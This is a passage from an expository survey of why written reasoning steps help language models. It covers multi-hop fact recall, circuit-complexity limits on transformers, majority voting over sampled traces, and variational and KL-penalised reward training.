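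When Balesni and colleagues put both facts in the same training document, Llama 3 8B could answer some of the new questions directly. It could also do so without fine-tuning when both facts were in the prompt. The same-document test is close to an ideal test of the locality account because the researchers changed little except which facts appeared together. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) similarly proves that, in a simplified setting, a model that learns A → B and B → C separately can't go directly from A to C, although it may learn to if a single training sequence contains both.

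Results are less extreme for facts that models learn in ordinary training. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested recent open models with their reasoning switched off, using chains of real facts from Wikidata such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" It excluded chains in which Wikidata directly links two entities that are not neighbors in the chain, and asked only about facts that the model knew individually. From memory, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. When the prompt stated the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains, the models answered every two-hop question correctly. The newest commercial models can do better from memory, answering some questions of four or five hops without writing any steps.

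So having the facts in one place helps a great deal but isn't strictly necessary, as Balesni and colleagues also showed. They taught Llama 3 8B only the first fact, such as an invented person's favorite programming language, and relied on the model's existing knowledge for the second, such as who created that language. No training document could have mentioned the invented person together with the creator, yet the model answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without written steps. It knew the second fact only about 65% of the time, so it answered nearly a third of the questions it could have answered by combining the facts perfectly.

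### Why a known fact can be hard to use

These partial successes suggest that success depends on the form in which a model has learned a fact. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on made-up facts. They trained it on every fact individually, but used only one group of facts in the two-hop training questions. The model eventually answered new two-hop questions perfectly when both facts came from that group, and improved noticeably when only the second did. When the second fact came from the other group, accuracy stayed near chance.

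Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what the different layers learn. In a two-hop question, the network has worked out the linking item (Hay, in the earlier example) by about the fifth layer, so the later layers have to look up the second fact. But when the network learns that fact separately, the early layers find the answer and the later layers only learn to pass it on to the output, so they never learn to look it up. When Zhang and colleagues changed the design so that the network's internal results went through the same layers a second time, the network could answer all the types of two-hop question.

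Writing the link down should have much the same effect. Once "Hay" is a token in the text, the next forward pass starts with it at the first layer, and the second hop becomes an ordinary question about a single fact. The 243 test pairs of Balesni and colleagues were like the unpracticed facts here, since the models had seen each fact only by itself. Balesni and colleagues don't explain why the models did better on the half-invented questions, but it may be because a fact from ordinary training has probably served as a second hop in many contexts.

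But the order of the layers can't fully explain the failure. Balesni and colleagues forced Llama 3 8B to store first facts in its earlier layers and second facts in later ones, and the model still failed to connect them. They suspected that a model represents an item differently when it is about to output it than when it has just read it.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found good evidence for this. Shi fine-tuned three models on facts that replaced ones they already knew, for example that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The models could state the new country, but without steps they often named the old country's head of state. They answered 30% of such questions correctly, compared with 51% to 54% of the same questions about their original facts. In most cases, the model's internal state for the phrase "the country this person is a citizen of" was still closer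 to the old country than to the new one. When Shi replaced that state with the one the model has after reading the new country's name, the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, rose to about 55%, from 21% to 28% depending on the training method.

Shi then added a training term that pushes the models toward this internal state from the start. The three models answered 62% to 71% of the questions correctly without writing steps or seeing any two-hop examples in training, so the new facts were easier to combine than the ones the models had learned originally. This is only one study, and it tested replaced facts, where the old answer interferes, but it shows that a model can learn facts separately and still combine them directly.

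The locality account needs a small amendment: seeing two things together makes a direct answer easy, but a model can also answer directly if it can use the second fact on a link it hasn't written down. Learning to do that in general seems to take a lot of data. Yao, Du and colleagues, in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models from scratch and found that the data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops. Written steps remove the need for most of that data, which agrees with the threefold saving in the artificial worlds.

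### What the account leaves out

Steps can also help a model recall a stored fact without inferring it from others. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives the example of where the band Oasis played their first show. A model could infer the venue from other facts, such as which Manchester clubs hosted new bands at the time. Or it could have the answer stored, fail to produce it immediately, and recall it after writing a little about the band's early history. Inference should help whether or not the model has stored the answer, while easier recall should help only if it has. The paper concludes that steps help mainly by easing recall. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about simple factual questions, where the traces rarely derive the answer but often mention related facts. The locality account could be extended to cover this, since related facts make the text resemble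 the documents in which the answer appeared, but the steps would no longer form a chain of inferences.

The artificial worlds are also very different from ordinary language. Their variables have two values, the links are nearly deterministic, and the training samples are lists of variables and values. A model that writes intermediate variables is therefore producing more of the kind of text it trained on. Prystawski and colleagues note that their results apply best to prompts without worked examples, like "Let's think step by step", and less well to prompts that demonstrate the reasoning. Their models learned only to predict text, so the experiment does not test what training by reward adds.

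A larger gap in this view is that it doesn't explain why steps help with calculation. Someone multiplying two long numbers already knows the multiplication table and the rules for carrying, so they aren't missing a connection between facts. The problem is hard because it takes many operations, some of which need the results of others. Filler tokens also help some models with multi-hop questions, even though they supply no connecting fact.

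The results of Detkov and colleagues support the same conclusion. With all the facts in the prompt, the models could combine at least 94% of chains of up to three hops, but the best model could combine only 29% of six-hop chains. On random networks of 50 to 60 points, with every connection listed in the prompt, the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models could name a neighbor of a given point 99% to 100% of the time, but a point two hops away only 9% to 40% of the time. Learning the facts in separate documents can't explain these failures, so something must also limit how much a model can work out before it writes its first token.

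## The view that steps add serial computation

This limit exists because nearly all language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers, and their designers fix the number of layers before training. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 and Qwen2.5-32B has 64. At each position in the text, a layer combines information from that position and earlier ones (called attention) and then processes the result, using only the output of the layer below. The network therefore runs through the same 28 or 64 layers whether the question is 2 + 2 or a long division, although a longer question increases the work within each layer.

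A problem's serial depth is the number of operations that must happen one after another because each needs the previous result. If a model's layers can't perform that many in sequence, the model can't compute the answer in one forward pass. Writing down an intermediate result, such as the linking name in a two-hop question, gets around this limit because the next forward pass reads it at the first layer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the result's depth to zero. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the network's "effective depth" as growing in proportion to the length of the trace.

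A language model can return the results of its later layers to the first layer only by writing a token. Later positions can also use the network's internal results for earlier tokens, but each layer receives results only from the layer below, so this information passes only to higher layers. With 100,000 possible tokens, each written token carries at most about 17 bits back to the first layer.

### Tracking a list of swaps

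Suppose five books stand on a shelf in the order A B C D E, and someone reads out a list of positions to swap.

| Swap positions | Order afterward |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 4 | D C A B E |
| 3 and 5 | D C E B A |

A model that writes out the right-hand column needs only the previous row and the next swap to produce each row, so the 400th row takes no more depth than the fourth. If it has to name the final order immediately, it must combine all the swaps in one forward pass.

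The model doesn't need a layer for every swap, though. With four swaps, it can combine the first two into a single rearrangement while it combines the other two, and then combine the results. This takes two rounds, and 1,000 swaps take ten. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, but the number of layers stays the same.

With two books, the final order depends on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and a network can count the swaps in a fixed number of rounds. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for five or more books.

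Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this problem. Without steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, which is what guessing a number from 1 to 5 gives. Even shallow networks solved it when they wrote the intermediate orders. To test whether the written orders helped only by giving the network more to learn from, the researchers also trained networks to predict the intermediate order at each point in the list without writing anything down. Those networks could not solve the task either.

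*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a list of rearrangements of five objects a network can follow in a single forward pass. Each item in a list was one of the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. Networks that wrote down every intermediate order were always right, on lists of up to 128 items. Without writing, a two-layer network kept track of about 8 items, a four-layer network about 30, and an eight-layer network about 110. For the two- and four-layer networks, this number stayed about the same however long the list was. Because the longest lists had 128 items, 110 may be close to the most that the test could measure.

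### Two classes of problems

Computer scientists sort problems by how the effort of solving them grows with the length n of the input. Two of their classes matter most here:

- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.
- TC0 contains the problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input is. The number of gates may grow as a power of n. Each gate can read any number of inputs at once and computes AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote.

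TC0 is broad enough to include multiplying and dividing whole numbers and sorting a list. NC1 lies between TC0 and P, where each gate reads only two inputs and the number of rounds may grow with the logarithm of n. The swap problem is in NC1 because swaps can be combined in pairs. David Barrington proved in 1986 that the swap problem with five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, so solving it in a fixed number of rounds would make it possible to do the same for every other problem in the class.

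Most researchers believe that no such solution exists (TC0 ≠ NC1), but nobody has proved it. Even the question of whether TC0 equals P was still open in August 2026, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

One forward pass of a transformer stays within TC0 because the number of layers is fixed and a circuit can do the arithmetic inside each layer in a fixed number of rounds. The proofs assume that the network stores its numbers with a precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is just enough to represent a position or a count. With a fixed number of bits per number, the network can compute less, and on long enough inputs it can't compute whether a count is odd or even.

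### What a given number of steps makes possible

For a transformer with a fixed number of layers, the main results are these:

| Written steps for an input of length n | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Also swap tracking, and anything else a machine with a fixed set of states can do |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

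The second row comes from Li and colleagues. Such a short trace adds nothing fundamental because a circuit can check every possible trace in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. For an input of about 1,000 tokens, for example, ten yes-or-no tokens can form only 1,024 traces.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved the last row in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. They showed that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer has no tape, so it computes the machine's current position from the moves recorded in the trace, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote. So t tokens are enough for anything a Turing machine can do in t steps. Conversely, an ordinary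 computer can simulate the transformer in roughly t² + n² steps, so a transformer that writes a polynomial number of tokens can solve only problems in P.

The construction assumes a slightly idealized network, in which each attention head spreads its attention equally over the highest-scoring tokens, no token attends to itself, and a layer can normalize a selected part of its input. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that running a large model a polynomial number of times is probably impractical.

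Li and colleagues used a different construction, with one token for each gate of a circuit. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs, the rest of the layer computes the output, and the model writes it down. With T tokens, a transformer can imitate any circuit of T gates, even at fixed precision. But the circuit's wiring is stored in the codes that mark each token's position, so every input length needs its own network. Training seems unlikely to produce anything like this.

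Feng and colleagues studied problems closer to school mathematics, namely arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, using whole numbers modulo a prime to avoid rounding. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can answer these directly at every length. If the transformer writes out ordinary working, simplifying one operation at a time, constant width is enough, with five layers for arithmetic expressions and four for the equations. They also trained transformers on both tasks and on two standard programming problems. Direct answers were mostly less than 60% accurate. With enough worked examples, the transformers learned to write complete solutions and could handle longer inputs than those they had trained on.

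In all these results, the gain comes from the model writing an intermediate result and reading it back. Filler tokens with fixed content give the network more positions to compute in but no more rounds of serial computation, so on their own they can't let it solve problems outside TC0.

The impossibility results are also limited, because they rule out only a network that is right on every input of every length. A network could still be right on nearly all inputs, or on all the inputs that anyone will ever type. A stronger result holds for the 60-order version of the swap problem. If TC0 ≠ NC1, a forward pass does hardly better than guessing once the list is long enough. The theorem doesn't give that length for a particular network, so measurements like those of He and colleagues are useful.

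### A limit that needs no conjecture

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit for networks with several layers without assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ. Their task is a chain of lookups. The prompt contains L tables, and the result of each lookup determines where to look in the next table. Most of the lookups also need part of a query at the end of the prompt. This query isn't available at the positions that hold the tables, because each position has access only to what comes before it. The network therefore can't combine the tables in advance, the way it could combine swaps in pairs, and has to do the lookups one after another.

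The theorem states that a transformer with L layers can't do L such lookups if

H × d × p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

Here H is the number of attention heads in a layer, d is the size of each head, p is the number of bits in each stored number, and n is the length of the prompt. A small network can do the task if it has one more layer, or if it has a single layer and writes the result of each lookup. This proves that written steps can make an otherwise infeasible task easy.

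The exponent makes the bound irrelevant in practice. Rearranging the formula shows that the bound applies only to prompts with at least (H × d × p)^(2^(4L)) tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, H × d × p is 28 × 128 × 16 = 57,344. Even with only one layer, that model would need a prompt of 57,344¹⁶ tokens, or about 10⁷⁶. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) puts the minimum at about 10^(10^34.4) tokens for the model's actual 28 layers and about 10^(10^77.8) for the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B. The benchmark prompts in that study had hundreds or thousands of tokens.

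So the theorem can't explain any observed failure. The proof doesn't rule out that real models could do 28 lookups without writing, but it doesn't show that they could. Kurtulush treats the bound as a motivation rather than a prediction, and did find that direct answers became less accurate as problems needed more successive operations.

### How many steps a problem needs

A polynomial number of tokens is enough for every problem in P, but that result doesn't show how many a given problem needs. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved minimum chain-of-thought lengths for a simplified transformer in which each attention head reads only the position with the highest score. For parity, which asks whether a string of N bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, they showed that the chain of thought must grow at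 least in proportion to N.

The proof sets a fraction of the input bits so that the attention heads focus on them, whatever the other bits are. Each internal result and each token of the trace then depends on only a small, constant number of the remaining bits. Fixing a few more bits per token therefore determines the whole trace and the answer. If the trace is much shorter than the input, most of the bits are still free at this point. But flipping any free bit changes the parity, so a trace that short can't always lead to the right answer.

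Amiri and colleagues found that traces must also grow at least linearly for multiplying numbers, finding the median of a list, and deciding whether one point in a network is reachable from another. For problems that a machine with a fixed set of states can solve, the simplified transformer needs either no steps or a number proportional to the input's length. An earlier paper, *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), showed that applying functions repeatedly requires a trace whose length is at least proportional to the square root of the problem's size.

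Real attention heads can average over many positions, which lets a network count, so some kinds of transformer can in principle compute parity without writing anything. But trained transformers struggle with it on long strings. Amiri and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 500 bits and had them write the running parity after every bit, or only after every k-th bit. The networks succeeded up to a k of about 3, so the trace could be shortened only by a small factor.

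### One long trace or many short ones

A developer with a fixed budget of tokens can generate either one long trace or many short ones whose answers are put to a majority vote. Long traces take more computation per token, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) show in *Let Me Think!* that on some problems short traces are still a much less effective use of computation.

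The problems concern graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The model gets a list of the lines, a starting point and two targets, and must find which target is connected to the start. Guessing is right half the time. One trace of polynomial length can solve every such problem. A majority vote over polynomially many traces of constant length stays close to 50% accuracy, assuming that TC0 doesn't contain every problem a computer can solve with very little memory. This is because producing the short traces in parallel and counting the votes takes only a fixed number of rounds, so the whole procedure stays within TC0.

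That result covers only traces whose length doesn't grow with the problem. To compare longer traces, Mirtaheri and colleagues designed graphs made of many sections in a row, each with a short route and one twice as long. Nothing at a junction indicates which route is short. With 20 sections, the chance of picking the short route every time is at most about one in a million. A trace with room for only the shortest path will therefore almost always end before it reaches a target, and its answer then has a 50% chance of being right. Its accuracy across all cases is at most about 50.00005%, and majority voting would need close to a trillion such traces to be right 80% of the time.

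Their theorem extends this to traces up to nearly one and a half times as long as the shortest path. The number of traces needed grows exponentially with the number of sections. If there are many sections, though, a single trace a little over twice as long as the shortest path almost always succeeds.

The exponential gap holds in a simplified model, where an algorithm can only look up the neighbors of points it has already found. Mirtaheri and colleagues give plausible but informal reasons why a transformer's trace should work this way. Their experiments support the idea, both with small transformers trained on the task and with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. In each case, there was a range in which compensating for slightly shorter traces required a large increase in their number.

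### Whether training finds a solution

Most of these theorems concern expressivity, meaning what a network could compute with the best possible weights. They prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that the model will then carry out the procedure without mistakes.

Training can miss a solution that exists. He and colleagues also tried a group of 60 rearrangements for which a fixed number of rounds is enough. On lists of 128, networks without steps reached only 25% accuracy. A network would get that score by working out the part of the answer that doesn't depend on the order of the list, which narrows the 60 possible answers to four, and then guessing among those.

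In the same study, networks that wrote only every second intermediate order, or fewer, did no better than guessing. Depth can't be the reason, since networks of the same size could track about 30 items in one pass. In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026), transformers that wrote 32 steps for 64 items were always right, but those that wrote 16 did no better than chance. Xu and Sato reported results from the better of two training methods, one of which removes steps gradually. It seems likely that the networks of He and colleagues could have used the shorter traces, but that their training didn't teach them to.

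Difficulty in training may also explain why models do badly at long multiplication without steps, even though it is in TC0. Amiri and colleagues point to sensitivity, which is how often changing one part of the input changes the answer. Flipping any bit of a string changes its parity, and multiplication is similarly sensitive. According to earlier work they describe, a transformer can represent a function this sensitive on long inputs only with very finely tuned weights, which ordinary training doesn't find. Written steps help because each one depends on only a few tokens.

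Results from large models are the clearest sign that depth isn't the whole explanation. He and colleagues described their 60-order task to Qwen3 models in words, as a series of rotations of an object. With only four rotations, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time after writing a trace, while no model scored above 3% without one. These models have dozens of layers, whereas a two-layer network trained on the task could track eight items. The Qwen3 models also failed on rearrangements that a network can in principle combine in a fixed number of rounds. They had enough layers but had not learned to use them for this task. So even for serial problems, much of the benefit of steps may come from breaking the problem into operations that the model has already learned, which is close to the locality account.

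Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that training can find a step-by-step solution. They analyzed a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights a little at a time to reduce errors. The transformer must track a state through a series of actions, and its training examples include the correct intermediate states. It learns to solve these problems by writing steps, including problems that are outside TC0 if TC0 ≠ NC1. Huang and colleagues describe this as the first such guarantee.

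How far the skill extends to longer problems depends on how many actions lead from one state to another. On a clock face, only one rotation takes the hand from 12 to 3. If exactly one action connects every pair of states in this way, a network trained on short problems can solve much longer ones. But if the task is to follow one book through a series of rearrangements of a shelf, many different rearrangements move it from position 1 to position 3. These act as distractors that spread the network's attention too thinly, so it can solve only problems that are longer than its training problems by a constant factor.

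Training the network on its own traces overcomes this. At each stage, it learns from traces it wrote for problems of one length and can then solve problems twice as long, so the number of stages needed grows only with the logarithm of the problem length.

This guarantee holds for a tiny network that learns an artificial task from correct steps. Nobody has proved anything similar for a large model that learns from ordinary text or from rewards for correct answers.

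A model may also have learned the procedure and still make errors when carrying it out. Qwen3-32B's accuracy with a full trace fell from 62% with four rotations to 29% with eight, although the extra rotations only require more of the same steps.

### Written steps and hidden vectors

If steps help by sending results back to the first layer, the results don't have to be words. Some experimental models feed a hidden vector, the list of numbers that the last layer produces, back in as the next input. Others, called looped transformers, run the whole text through the same layers several times, much like Zhang and colleagues' network, which answered two-hop questions after a second pass. A fixed number of repetitions still leaves the network within TC0, so here too the number of repetitions has to grow with the problem.

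Xu and Sato compared both methods with written steps. They represented a problem as a diagram of operations, with arrows showing which results each operation needs. A model that writes tokens can work through the diagram one operation at a time, so the number of steps it needs is proportional to the number of operations. A hidden vector can hold many results at once, so a model that uses one can do all the operations whose inputs are ready in the same round. If the network is wide enough, it needs only as many rounds as there are operations in the longest chain. For example, combining 64 rearrangements in pairs takes 63 operations but only six rounds.

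The experiments match this closely. The table gives the accuracy in percent, with n as the size of the problem.

| Method | Repetitions or steps | Combining rearrangements (n = 64) | Graph connectivity (n = 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped transformer | 2 | 0.8 | 80.8 |
| Looped transformer | 4 | 0.8 | 95.8 |
| Looped transformer | 6 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Written steps | 8 | 0.8 | 81.0 |
| Written steps | 16 | 0.8 | 81.4 |
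| Written steps | 32 | 100.0 | 88.2 |
| Written steps | 64 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Each repetition in a looped transformer takes more computation than a written step, because it recomputes every position while a written step adds just one. Xu and Sato argue that the two take a similar amount of time on current hardware, because most of the time for a written step goes to fetching stored results from memory.

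Written steps have a different kind of advantage because the model draws tokens at random, which lets it carry out randomized algorithms. Suppose the task is to estimate how many settings of a row of switches would turn on a light. Trying every setting takes too long, but a model can test random ones and estimate the total from the share that work. For some counting problems, computer scientists know fast randomized methods but no equally good method without randomness. If no such nonrandom method exists for some problems, a model with written steps can approximate counts that a model with hidden vectors cannot, even with polynomially many repetitions.

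Xu and Sato also tested random sampling. They had models color the points of a graph so that no two connected points shared a color, and every valid coloring was supposed to be equally likely. The model with written steps came closer to this even distribution than the looped transformer, which kept returning to a smaller set of colorings.

The comparison depends on how Xu and Sato define the hidden-vector models, which have no randomness until they produce an output token. Adding random noise to the vectors would presumably remove the difference. But in the models people use today, randomness enters when the model picks a token, so each trace is one draw from a distribution over possible solutions.

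## The view that reasoning is sampling from a distribution over solutions

A model that picks its tokens at random can write many different solutions to the same question. Call a trace z followed by an answer y a solution. Its probability is

P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

Each run of the model draws one solution from this distribution. Statisticians would call the trace a latent variable, because it affects the answer but people usually don't want to predict the trace itself. The total probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of the solutions that end in it. For the correct answer, this sum is the induced answer probability.

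On this view, reliability is a property of the whole distribution. If a model has a 0.4 probability of sampling a solution that reaches the correct answer, it will get the question right on about 40% of runs, so a single run shows little about its reliability. The view is compatible with different accounts of how the model computes each step. The network might be connecting facts it learned separately or extending its serial computation, and either process would produce a distribution over solutions.

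The most probable solution does not always contain the most probable answer. Suppose a model writes one particular wrong solution 10% of the time, and each of 20 different correct solutions 3% of the time. The wrong solution is the most probable single solution, but the correct answer has a total probability of 60%. Greedy decoding may well produce the wrong answer.

### Majority voting

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, replaced greedy decoding with a vote. They sampled 40 traces per question and returned the most common final answer. The share of traces that end in a given answer estimates that answer's total probability across all possible traces, so the vote estimates which answer is most probable.

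Sampling several solutions and choosing the most common final answer should improve accuracy, because correct solutions should agree on the answer more often than wrong ones do. In "Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models", this voting raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, and on CommonsenseQA from 79.0% to 80.7%. A much weaker model, UL2, went from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K.

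Giving more weight to more probable traces worked far worse, with 59.9% accuracy on GSM8K. Sampling already produces probable traces more often, so this weighting counts their probability twice. It also favors short traces, because each additional token lowers the probability of the whole trace.

The name "majority voting" is a little misleading, since the winning answer only needs more votes than any other. Take two questions that a model gets right 40% of the time. On the first, three wrong answers have 20% each. On the second, one wrong answer has 45%, and the remaining 15% of traces all give different answers. If the winner of a tie is random, the chance that the vote is correct is roughly:

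| Number of votes | Three wrong answers at 20% | One wrong answer at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 51% | 45% |
| 100 | 99% | 29% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 4% |

On the second question, five votes help slightly because they filter out the stray answers. With more votes, the wrong answer becomes increasingly likely to win because it is slightly more probable than the correct one. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, as the number of votes grows, the chance that the correct answer beats a given rival approaches 1 if it is more probable than the rival, 0 if it is less probable, and one half if the two are equally probable.

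The number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the top two answers, according to *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025). A gap of 5 points therefore takes about 16 times as many votes to resolve as a gap of 20. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a guarantee for a finite number of votes. With K votes, m possible answers and a gap of γ, the vote returns the most probable answer with probability at least

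1 − (m − 1) × exp(−Kγ²/2)

For the first question, this formula guarantees 99% only after about 285 votes, though 100 are enough in practice.

### What voting adds to current models

*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) used at least 80 traces per question to estimate how accurate 11 open models would be with unlimited votes. The table shows the percentage correct for four of the models.

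| Model | AIME 2025, one trace | AIME 2025, unlimited votes | GPQA-Diamond, one trace | GPQA-Diamond, unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3 | 83.3 | 65.8 | 72.7 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 62.7 | 76.7 | 66.1 | 69.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4 | 90.0 | 64.2 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 85.8 | 90.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 |

Voting clearly still helps, although AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. It also doesn't have to take much compute. Komiyama and colleagues stopped sampling once one answer had a convincing lead. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, this method used an average of three traces per question and matched the accuracy of always sampling ten.

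The strongest model in the table gained the least, partly because it had less room to improve. Strong models also tend to repeat their mistakes. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that leading models gave the same answer in all five samples on 92% to 97% of the questions in one official American law school admission test. Their few errors were also the same in all five samples, so a vote could not correct them.

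Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether reasoning itself causes this repetition. The study ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so each model's weights were the same in both conditions. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question matched more often in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 points.

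That should make voting less useful, but reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct, from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly canceled out. Across eight models on MATH-500, going from one sample to eight added 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 for the others, about a quarter of the possible improvement in both cases.

Voting can also make a correct answer less likely on many questions while raising average accuracy. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled 64 answers to each GPQA-Diamond question from two small non-reasoning models. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, yet average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This is possible because the losses on individual questions can be smaller than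 the gains. If a model gives the correct answer 10% of the time and another answer more often, voting can lower the chance of a correct answer by at most 10 points. If the correct answer is the most common one at 40%, voting can raise that chance by up to 60 points.

Agreement between samples is a poor guide to which hard questions to vote on. Bahuguna found that where Llama-3-8B's samples agreed most, the most common answer was correct only 28.6% of the time. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) explains that voting removes random variation between samples but can't detect an error that most of them share. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by the model's confidence, in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none was significantly better than a plain vote.

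Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured how often voting fails to select a correct answer that is among the samples. They analyzed 256 traces per MATH-500 problem from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model that was right about 27% of the time with one trace. Voting reached 45% accuracy after about 64 traces and then hardly improved, although 88% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the samples. Bay and Yearick conclude that the model's main difficulty is recognizing correct answers rather than producing them. The gap between 45% and 88% probably exaggerates this difficulty, because the 88% is a pass@k score, which counts lucky guesses.

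Their data also shows why the shape of the distribution matters. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems the model usually got wrong. On those problems, its wrong answers were scattered enough for the correct one to win the vote.

### Learning from traces that reach the right answer

If developers know the correct answer, they can train the model on the traces that lead to it. Bayes' theorem gives the distribution of traces among runs that end correctly, called the posterior:

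P(z | x, y) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z) / P(y | x)

The denominator is the induced answer probability. It was 0.23 in the juggler example, where the model writes the right number of golf balls only 20% of the time. Runs with the right number contribute 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 of that, so they make up 83% of the model's correct runs. A model that learned to write the right number 83% of the time would answer correctly 79% of the time.

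The other 17% of the runs that reach the right answer contain a wrong number, so training on the posterior also reinforces some bad reasoning.

The simplest way to sample from the posterior is to run the model many times and keep the traces that end correctly. This is slow on hard questions, where correct runs are rare. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) instead stores one trace for each question and repeatedly updates it using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random procedure that preserves the posterior. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* trains a model to produce such traces directly.

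Zhou and colleagues use a second model, which sees the correct answer as a hint and writes traces that might lead to it. If q is this helper's distribution over traces, then

log P(y | x) ≥ (average over q of log P(y | x, z)) − KL(q ‖ P(z | x))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same. The first term is high when the helper's traces lead to the correct answer. The second term penalizes traces that the main model would rarely write without the hint. The right-hand side is called a lower bound, and training that raises it is called variational.

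If the helper always writes the right number of golf balls, the first term is log 0.95 and the penalty is log(1/0.2), so the bound is log 0.19, slightly below the true value of log 0.23. The bound equals the true value when the helper's traces follow the posterior exactly. The bound is useful because developers can estimate it from a few traces, without summing over all of them.

A helper that sees the answer may just copy it into the trace. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained their helper on traces that the main model had written without a hint, giving more weight to traces that more often led to the correct answer. They then used the helper's traces to train the final model.

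Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 55.7% on five sets of mathematics problems after training with this method, compared with 51.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same 16,710 questions. The comparison is slightly uneven because the variational method added a generated trace for each question. But extra traces alone don't explain the improvement, since the average was only 48.2% when the helper generated them without the hint. The gain was smaller for Qwen2.5-32B, from 70.3% to 72.0%.

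### Reward training as reweighting

Reinforcement learning also makes successful traces more likely. A common version subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model:

maximize (average reward) − β × KL(new model ‖ base model)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best possible solution has a simple form. Each output keeps its probability under the base model, multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward:

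new P(z, y | x) = base P(z, y | x) × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out, rewrites the objective as

β log Z − β × KL(new model ‖ reweighted base model)

The first term doesn't depend on the new model, and the second is best when the KL divergence is zero, meaning the new model equals the reweighted one.

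Suppose the base model is right 20% of the time, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.5. The factor for correct outputs is exp(2), or about 7.39, and the factor for wrong ones is 1. The new success rate is

0.2 × 7.39 / (0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8) ≈ 0.65

A stronger penalty (β = 1) would give 40%, and a weaker one (β = 0.25) would give 93%. As β approaches zero, only correct outputs remain, in the same proportions to one another as before, so the model's traces follow the posterior, the same distribution that variational training uses.

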